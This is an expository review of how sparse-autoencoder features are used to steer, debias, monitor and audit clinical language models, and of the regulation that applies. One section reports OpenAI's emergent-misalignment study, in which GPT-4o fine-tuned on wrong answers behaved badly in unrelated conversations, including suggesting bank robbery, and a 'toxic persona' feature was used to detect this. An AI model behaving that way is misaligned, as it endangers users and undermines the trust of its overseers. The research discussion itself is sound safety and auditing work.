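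They then clamped the feature to zero for all questions and compared this with rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?". A question counts as changed here if any of its paraphrases gets a different answer.

| Method | Questions with a changed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 clamped to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
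| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Clamping another feature of similar strength left the figure at 15.4%, so the effect is specific to the original feature. On the 4,407 test questions, clamping made about 210 more answers consistent and about 57 more wrong. Rewriting improved consistency by two-thirds as much and lost about half as much accuracy, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, clamping reduced the share of answers that changed from 42.4% to 33.8%.

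The test probably included some faulty paraphrases. It used 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions, but the final benchmark has only 3,266, so the researchers apparently ran the test before a language model filtered out paraphrases with a different meaning. A changed answer to one of those paraphrases could be correct. Repeating the test on the filtered questions would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Checking features against the picture

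Consistent answers can also come from ignoring the image. MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than the 4B model (9.4% against 18.2% on questions about whether a finding is present), but it gave the same answer to 85.0% of questions when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares other such models with text-only ones and reaches the conclusion in its title. Clamping feature 3818 lowered the 4B model's 66.4% to 63.1%, and swapping in another patient's X-ray then changed slightly more answers than it did without clamping. The clamped model therefore seems to rely a little more on the image.

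The same checks could show whether a feature responds to the image or to the text. If a "pacemaker" feature stays active when a blank image replaces the X-ray, it is responding to the text. If it disappears when the pacemaker is edited out of the X-ray and returns when the pacemaker is restored, it probably represents the pacemaker in the image. Text models can't be checked this way because their only information about the patient's condition is the words of the note, which makes a feature for a disease hard to separate from a feature for its vocabulary.

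SAE-Rad once described a dialysis catheter that was visible in the X-ray but missing from the radiologist's report. Comparing the two reports would count the catheter as a false finding. Both studies that steered written reports relied on such comparisons or on an automatic judge that was not given the image. Radiologists could estimate how many of RadVLM's 1,112 additional findings counted as false are actually wrong by comparing a sample of steered reports with the X-rays.

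## Features for race and for hospital-specific wording

A clinical model can base its answer on information that shouldn't affect it, such as the patient's race or one hospital's stock phrases. The answer doesn't reveal this, and deleting the obvious words from the input doesn't prevent it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at hospitals in Boston and New York. Classifiers could still distinguish Black patients from White patients, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78 respectively. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73. Physicians who read a sample of the notes guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, so a clinician checking the model's input would probably miss the cues too.

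Some of the cues to race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others came from how nurses described patients. Bruising and redness appeared more often in notes on White patients, perhaps because nurses miss these signs on darker skin, and "very demanding" appeared more often in notes on Black patients. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues assigned a treatment to eligible White patients 30 percentage points more often than to eligible Black patients. They trained a classifier on these decisions without including race as an input, and it recommended the treatment almost 10 percentage points less often for Black patients.

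Hospital-specific wording can cause similar problems. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026) describes a model trained to detect self-harm from emergency triage notes at a large Melbourne hospital. Its AUPRC, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.85 there to 0.78 at a regional hospital in the same state. Triage notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings that vary between hospitals, but AUPRC also depends on how common self-harm is among the patients, so wording may explain only part of the drop.

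### Finding a race feature

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched for race features in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model. They used discharge summaries of adults who described themselves as Black or White, taken from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict race from each feature's highest activation in a summary. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to references to African-American ethnicity.

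Many existing feature names were useless for clinical text. Neuronpedia described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the summaries the feature fired on heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model rename the features based on clinical examples.

The race feature alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. These AUCs don't prove that the feature picks up cues subtler than explicit mentions of race, even though only 4.3% of the summaries contain such mentions. About a tenth of the Boston patients in Adam and colleagues' data were Black. If doctors mention race mainly for Black patients, the mentions could appear in about 40% of those patients' summaries, and a feature that responded only to them would have an AUC of about 0.7.

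The passages that activate the feature are better evidence. The feature fires on "Black" and "African-American", and on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy), both of which are more common in Black women. It also fires on incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

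### Strengthening the feature

To see whether the feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked them to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. When they strengthened the feature, the smaller model described every patient as Black and the larger model described 78% as Black. The share of patients rated at risk of belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

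In one case, the unsteered model wrote that the note didn't mention race and answered no. The steered model wrote "African American", answered yes, and gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. None of the steered explanations in either model cited race.

The effect is large, but race may not be the whole cause. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that sparse autoencoders tend to merge concepts that often occur together into one feature. This feature fires on gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have added violence directly. The models also wrote down the patient's race before they answered, which could have influenced the rest. Starting an unsteered model's answer with "Race: African American" would show how much those words alone affect the rest.

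The comparison with White patients is also imperfect. In the middle layers, the features for "white" fired on phrases such as "white blood cell" too, so Ahsan and Wallace had to use features from later layers, where steering may have less effect.

### Removing it

Ahsan and Wallace then had the models invent short patient descriptions, 500 for each condition, and counted how many patients were Black. They compared removing the race feature with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

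| Condition | Model | Black patients, unchanged model | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature lowered the share by 34 points on average, and the instruction lowered it by 18. Gestational hypertension and fibroids are more common in Black women, so a lower share isn't necessarily more accurate, but the unchanged models clearly exaggerated the link.

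Removing race features had almost no effect with real notes. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each note, one describing the patient as African-American and one as White, and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether to offer pain medication in cases from Q-Pain, where the patient should receive it. This time they removed every feature they had identified as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap in the table is the model's "yes" score minus its "no" score for the Black version, minus the same difference for the White version.

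| Task | Model | Gap | Reduction from removing features | Effect of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none | overcorrected |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 | reduced |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | none | reduced |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 | reduced |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | none | reduced |

A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race therefore worked better, except for cocaine abuse, where it made "yes" more likely for White patients. Removing the features in five layers at once did no better than removing them in one. The gaps are modest. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a gap of 0.51 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%, and a gap of 0.15 raises it to 54%. The study doesn't report how many answers differed between the two versions. In the pain cases, the smaller model's answers favoured Black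 patients and the larger one's favoured White patients.

Newer models may have less of this bias, at least in treating pain. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on the Q-Pain cases and six of their own, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, and pain ratings hardly differed between groups. Opioid decisions varied more, so the study could have missed a real difference in them. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. These findings don't contradict the Gemma-2 results, because small shifts in scores often leave the written answer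 unchanged.

### Why the information survives

Adding the word "African-American" to a note created the gap, but removing the features for African-American ethnicity left most of it. Information about race must have affected the answer through something other than those features.

By the middle layers, attention may already have copied information about race to later tokens, where other features represent it. A more specific feature, such as one for sickle cell disease, could also absorb part of the race signal. Some of the signal may lie in the reconstruction error.

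Even without these complications, many weak cues add up. Suppose ten features each carry an independent hint of race, and the two groups' averages on feature $i$ differ by $d_i = 0.4$ standard deviations. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the best combination of the features has

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature alone has an AUC of 0.61 and all ten together have 0.81. After one is removed, the other nine still have 0.80.

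Several studies suggest that models do spread race out like this. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, switched the gender of every invented patient by patching a single middle layer of the open model OLMo-7B. Race depended on both early and middle layers, and patching changed it less reliably. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that explicit labels in clinical notes and indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country, involved only some of the same neurons in the three models they examined. Suppressing the features for a label might therefore leave the effect of a cue like "required a Spanish interpreter" unchanged. In a study of mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no dictionary features specific to race, although a difference-of-means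 direction for race changed the decisions.

Editing that kind of direction may work better than removing features. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that screen job applicants. When the prompt included realistic details about the company, the models favoured Black and female applicants despite instructions against bias, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. In open models, they computed difference-of-means directions for race and gender at every layer and moved each activation along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. The remaining bias was always below 2.5%. The failure on clinical notes may therefore come from removing a few features rather than from editing activations in general. Applying the midpoint edit to Ahsan and Wallace's notes would test this.

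### When race or ancestry matters

A model that could not represent race would be worse at some medical tasks. Suppose a blood disease affects 1 in 100 people of one ancestry, 1 in 1,000 of everyone else and 2 in 1,000 overall, and a symptom multiplies the odds of having it by 20. A patient with the symptom has about a 17% chance of the disease in the first group and 2% in the second. A model that ignored ancestry would estimate about 4% for both, which might be too low for a doctor to order a test that the first patient needs. Once the test result is in the record, ancestry adds very little information.

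Ahsan and Wallace make a similar distinction. They don't want to force equal predictions for both groups in every task, because that could discard relevant clinical information. They chose tasks in which the model should look for evidence in one patient's own history, so the rate of fibroids among Black women should not affect the answer. But a single feature covers both the clinical information and the stereotype. The race feature also fires on gestational hypertension, so removing it could weaken the model's representation of that condition along with the stereotype.

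Knowing a patient's race could help correct a bias in the notes. If nurses overlook bruising on dark skin, a note that doesn't mention bruises is weaker evidence of their absence in a Black patient than in a White one.

### Training a model to ignore a hospital's formatting

A hospital's formatting has fewer legitimate uses than race, so it is safer to suppress. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, suppress it during training. They used two encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, to predict from a discharge note whether an intensive-care patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Encoders are language models that turn text into numbers for a classifier and don't write answers. The data were 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, about 3.7% of them for patients who died.

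Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the encoders' activations. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, assess each feature three times from the ten passages that activated it most. They suppressed a feature only if the model labelled it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to death in all three runs. Examples include features for line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in the research data. Notes in a working hospital don't contain these placeholders, so a model that relied on them would lose that signal once deployed.

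They froze the encoder up to the autoencoder's layer, subtracted the artefact features at that layer and trained the later layers on what remained. The subtraction stays in place when the model is used. The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, using the type of autoencoder that gave the highest F1 at the standard cut-off of 0.5.

| Encoder and layer | AUC | F1, standard cut-off | F1, tuned cut-off |
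|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 → 0.858 | 0.260 → 0.296 | 0.294 → 0.300 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 → 0.842 | 0.255 → 0.287 | 0.261 → 0.292 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 → 0.874 | 0.176 → 0.279 | 0.329 → 0.341 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 → 0.853 | 0.203 → 0.323 | 0.279 → 0.307 |

The large gains at the standard cut-off mostly reflect a change in the scale of the predicted risks. When Mu and Chen tuned the cut-off on separate data, none of their eight main comparisons showed a significant gain in F1, though AUC rose significantly in four. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of these results. The predicted risks became more realistic in seven of the eight comparisons, but even the best were off by about 13 percentage points on average, a large error given that under 4% of patients died.

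A control experiment gives the method better support. Suppressing artefact features improved the results, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, so the choice of features matters. But deleting the artefacts from the notes before training worked about as well as suppressing their features for ClinicalBERT at layer 11, with an AUC of 0.855 and a tuned F1 of 0.300, though it did less well in other settings. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) also proposes removing templated text, and leaves the effect on transfer between hospitals to future work.

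Mu and Chen haven't tested that transfer either. They applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, where the Clinical-Longformer model from the last row raised F1 from 0.222 to 0.331, but AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.843. Both collections come from the same hospital, though the templates and record software differ. Mu and Chen say this isn't a test of a new setting.

No clinician judged the features, and some of the labels look wrong. One feature that raises the predicted risk of death is labelled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of lung disease. But the language model's description of it is "worsening of existing symptoms", and the example passage lists fever, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice to patients going home. Another feature that raises the risk fires on a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. Both may be stock phrases that the judge model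 failed to filter out, since asking the same model three times doesn't catch a mistake it makes every time.

### Editing activations or retraining

Removing a feature at run time needs no labelled cases, and a user can turn the removal on or off for each task. A hospital could leave race available for a question about sickle cell disease and remove it for one about pain relief. But the later layers are unchanged and can use any trace of race that remains, as they apparently did in the Gemma-2 models.

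Retraining lets the later layers adapt to the loss of a feature, but it needs thousands of labelled notes and produces a model for only one task. It also still rewards the shortcut. If a note's layout predicts death in the training data, the later layers can learn to detect the layout from features that nobody suppressed. The same would happen with race if the labels were biased treatment decisions like those in the simulation by Adam and colleagues. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead removes the false link from the weight changes during fine-tuning and leaves the concept itself available to the model. In principle this suits race better, since a model could still use ancestry where it matters.

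Whichever method they use, researchers can check for leftover information by training a new probe on the edited activations. An AUC near 0.5 for race would mean that the probe predicts race no better than chance. If the AUC stays high, researchers can run the model on pairs of notes that differ only in race to see whether race still changes its output.

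## Monitoring, auditing and regulating with features

A hospital that doesn't trust features enough to edit a model's answers with them could still use them to check those answers. A feature needn't be as reliable for checking as for editing, because a person decides what to do about the result.

| Use | What someone would have to show first |
|---|---|
| Flagging a doubtful answer for review | Risk estimates that hold for new patients, a tolerable number of false alarms at the real rate of emergencies, and the same performance after every model update |
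| Giving evidence to an auditor who is looking for faults in a model | Feature names that predict activity on new text, findings that recur with a second dictionary, and few false leads on sound models |
| Changing answers in a live system | All of the above, plus a prospective test in which steering corrects more answers than it spoils and patients do better than with a plain instruction |

A prospective test fixes the method in advance and applies it to patients who arrive afterwards. None of the steering studies described earlier included one. A hospital could begin by running an alarm with its output hidden from staff and comparing that output with patients' outcomes. It would then have to test the alarm with staff, since even an accurate alarm is useless if nurses learn to ignore it. Building the steering change into training, as Mu and Chen did with formatting features, would not remove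 the need for these tests.

### How often an alarm is right

*Interpretability without actionability* suggests using a probe as a separate safety monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, instead of trying to correct the model. How well this works depends heavily on how rare hazards are. Of the study's 200 real patient messages, physicians judged 12 (6%) to be hazardous.

Suppose an alarm flags 90% of hazardous messages (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 messages, 60 are hazardous and the alarm flags 54 of them. It also flags 94 of the 940 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

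$$\frac{54}{54+94} \approx 36\%$$

The same alarm would be correct 84% of the times it fired on the study's full set of 400 cases, 36% of which were hazardous. For half of its alarms to be correct at the 6% rate, it would need a specificity of about 94%. The 6% rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only twelve hazards. They are consistent with rates from about 3.5% to 10%, at which 25% to 51% of alarms would be correct. Emergencies that need an ambulance are presumably rarer still. If they made up 1% of messages, 8% of alarms would be correct.

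An alarm is most useful when the model has missed something. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 9 of the 12 real hazards and correctly cleared 170 harmless messages. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an alarm run on these 179 messages that the model judged harmless would catch about 8 hazards and flag 17 harmless messages, so about a third of its alarms would be correct. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the cases a model misses may also be harder for a probe.

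A monitor that reports a risk must also be calibrated, which means that half of the messages it rates at 50% should turn out to be hazardous. A probe trained on the study's 400 cases would have learned from a hazard rate of 36%. If only the rate changed when a hospital started using it, its odds would be too high by a factor of

$$\frac{0.36/0.64}{0.06/0.94} \approx 8.8$$

A reading of 50% would then mean a risk of about 10%. A hospital that knows its own hazard rate can correct for this, but its patients and their wording will also differ, so it needs to check the corrected readings on its own messages. That check takes a lot of data, because even if the alarm caught 54 of the 60 hazards in 1,000 messages, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

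When physicians have already labelled a hazard, an ordinary probe on the model's full activations may detect it better than a set of features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* compared the two approaches in a small model of coded patient records. In tests designed to keep later entries from revealing the outcome, classifiers on the full activations reached AUCs of 0.880 and 0.914 on two intensive-care collections, while classifiers on features reached 0.871 and 0.836. Only 21% of the features recurred when training started from different random weights.

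Features add a readable reason to an alarm, but they can still be a poor guide to the quality of an answer. In the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, feature readings were not significantly better than guessing at predicting which replies clinicians preferred.

### Moving to a new hospital or a new model

Features can transfer fairly well between hospitals if the model stays the same. *Glyph* trained dictionaries on abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from one site, then applied them unchanged at other sites. At the first site, it found 4,463 links between features and diagnoses made one to four years later. Of these links, 69.3% recurred in a separate internal test group of patients and 74.3% at a second site, which had many more patients than the internal group, making weak links easier to confirm. A third site, in another state, had too few laboratory results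 to test the links involving laboratory features, and 54.7% of the remaining links recurred there.

Retraining a model during an update can change the directions that a dictionary or probe relies on. The feature names and alarm thresholds may then be wrong even if the model's answers look much the same. A hospital would need to repeat the validation after each update, ideally on a fixed set of cases plus some recent ones.

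### A warning sign during training

An auditor can tolerate more false leads than a nurse because the auditor has time to investigate them. The best example of features helping an audit is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

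To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's original training text. They used 44 test prompts to compare the features' activity before and after the harmful training, then tried steering with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten of these controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Strengthening them made the original model misbehave, and suppressing them made the retrained models behave better.

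The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. Plausibly, the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and the wrong answers made it more likely to do so in general.

The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. Its activity also rose substantially when 5% of the health answers in the training data were subtly wrong, although the models still scored 0% on the test for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. A company training a medical model on imperfect data could therefore have noticed a problem by monitoring the feature, even when the test showed none.

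Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward audit because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily, and had trained the models so briefly that the old dictionary still worked. They also ranked features by activity on the training data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise that they mattered.

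The main limitation for medicine is that strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, so low activity in that feature wouldn't show that the model's medical advice is correct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also blur the differences between the characters a model can play, which a single feature might not detect. An auditor would also need to know how much the feature's activity rises after harmless training on real clinical notes, some of which describe violence and abuse.

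### Features as a second opinion

Shen checks other models' predictions using the 162 Llama features selected for predicting trial completion. In SAE-Audit's probe, each feature present in a trial's protocol multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, $e^{w_j}$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight. SAE-Audit can therefore list the most influential features and quote the passage where each is most active.

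On 1,000 trials, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, which is the average of its accuracy on completed trials and its accuracy on stopped trials. Two language models that answered directly, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-luna, scored 61.2% and 64.5%. All three scores are modest, since guessing gives 50%.

The probe's explanations were better than its predictions. Shen found that deleting the passages it quoted changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. For two language models that quoted evidence for their own answers, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.2, and 16–19% of their quotations could not be found in the protocol. On another task, predicting the number of participants, all three had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9.

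Shen also turned the active features into written statements of how trials with each feature had usually ended, and had deepseek-v4-flash use them to revise its answer. The model's balanced accuracy on 250 trials rose from 61.0% to 71.2%. This somewhat overstates the gain, because Shen reported the version of the method that performed best on each task's test trials. One fixed version gained 9.1 points on average across five prediction tasks.

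When Shen reversed the direction of every piece of evidence, the model's accuracy on trial completion fell 18.2 points below its unaided level. The model evidently followed the evidence even when the evidence was wrong, and a clinician might likewise follow a convincing but mistaken feature reading.

SAE-Audit uses Llama's features, so it shows what Llama detects in a protocol, not how the audited model reached its answer. The features also show associations rather than causes. For example, a requirement to confirm cancer under the microscope is associated with trials stopping early, but dropping the requirement would be unlikely to prevent a trial from stopping early. Shen acknowledges that the method still needs a prospective test of its clinical usefulness.

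### Finding an error in medical search

Features explain a result more directly when the system itself uses them to produce it. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, built such a system for searching medical literature at the health technology company Doctolib. This kind of search matters for language models because many of them look up documents before answering. A sparse autoencoder represents each question and each passage by at most 64 active features out of 3,072. The system then ranks passages by

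$$\text{score} = \sum_i q_i\, p_i$$

where $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the question and the passage, after scaling each list to length 1. Every feature's contribution to the score is therefore exact.

One question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked 4th, and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The acne passage gained 0.150 from a feature for retinoids, 0.056 from one for laboratories and 0.050 from one for surveillance. It gained nothing from a feature for infant health. The correct passage gained more from that feature, but it listed the tests without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". An engineer can see from this that the system gave higher scores for matching vocabulary and too little weight to the kind of patient.

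Such a diagnosis depends on accurate feature names. When a language model used the names to predict which texts would activate each feature, its predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.44 on the collection used for training and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. Five clinicians did better, and their averaged judgments were right for 27 of 30 passages. But their test drew on the 60 features with the best interpretability scores, so it provides little evidence about a typical feature. Metzger and colleagues recommend having several physicians label medical features and recording their disagreements, which would at least show which names are unclear.

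This version of the search system raised the ranking score from 53.1 to 57.1 out of 100 on new questions from the training collection, but lowered it from 77.2 to 68.8 on another medical collection.

### Are explanations a false hope?

Doubts about explaining medical AI predate the use of sparse autoencoders in the field. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that the methods of the time were unlikely to build justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and caution against making explainability a requirement.

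Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a scan on which an explanation highlights the area around a kidney. A clinician can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place, and so has to rely on intuition. Explanations may also make wrong predictions harder to recognise, according to experimental evidence cited in *To explain or not to explain?*

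Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both explanation and validation. Every tool needs thorough testing, but trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may differ from the patients who later depend on the tool. An explanation could expose an implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also think the kidney example applies mostly to images. In a patient record, a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning, and a clinician can compare it with other findings.

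Another objection is that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Cinà and colleagues answer that AI is more like a complex device, such as an X-ray machine, which only specialists may operate because they need to understand how it can fail.

Sparse autoencoders seem to solve only part of the problem with the kidney. A feature has a name as well as a location, but the name can be wrong, as it was for the vehicle-repair feature that fired on heart valve replacements. A clinician who sees the label "heart failure" can't tell whether the feature represents heart failure. Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism therefore still holds for decisions about one patient, but it is weaker for developers, who can test a feature on thousands of cases and discard it if it fails.

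In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects more fundamentally, arguing that explaining an opaque model is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that developers should build models people can understand from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule Rudin proposed, under which nobody could use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, the rule would probably rarely allow opaque models in such decisions.

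Rudin's rule is reasonable for predicting risk from a short list of measurements. Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms. The rule is harder to apply to free text, such as a patient's message, which no simple score can process. Even Steerling-8B, with its named concepts, performed poorly at triage. Shen's probe is a partial compromise. Anyone can follow how it adds up the features, but the features still come from an opaque language model. Under the rule, a hospital would at least have to compare such a system with a simple checklist.

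### What European and US rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", as quoted in *Interpretability without actionability*. The Act treats medical devices more strictly than cars or aircraft. Its full high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, but apply to cars and aircraft mainly through the laws of each sector, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

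Most of these duties are not yet in force for medical devices. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions cover systems for public authorities. Replacing the language model inside such a device could therefore bring it under the Act, if the replacement counts as a significant design change. The European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

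Legal 500 reports that developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, and that since 2 August 2026 users have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft emphasises transparency throughout a device's life and includes an expectation that clinicians can identify a model's errors, according to *Interpretability without actionability*. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. The agency has also cleared many devices that use opaque models, as *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out.

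The European duty and the US draft both concern what people should be able to notice when they use a system. Neither requires access to activations or features, so a developer might meet that aim with clear instructions, test results and warnings. *Interpretability without actionability* argues that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people find and correct errors, rather than assume it does because it reveals something about the model. A feature display would then need the same kind of testing as any other alarm.

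Hospitals that use closed models can't run that feature test themselves, because only the developer can access the activations. OpenAI could look for the toxic persona in GPT-4o because it owned the model. A hospital could ask for such an audit in its contract, or choose an open model it can inspect. It could also run an open model alongside the closed one, as Shen did, but if the closed model overlooked an allergy, the open model's features wouldn't show why.
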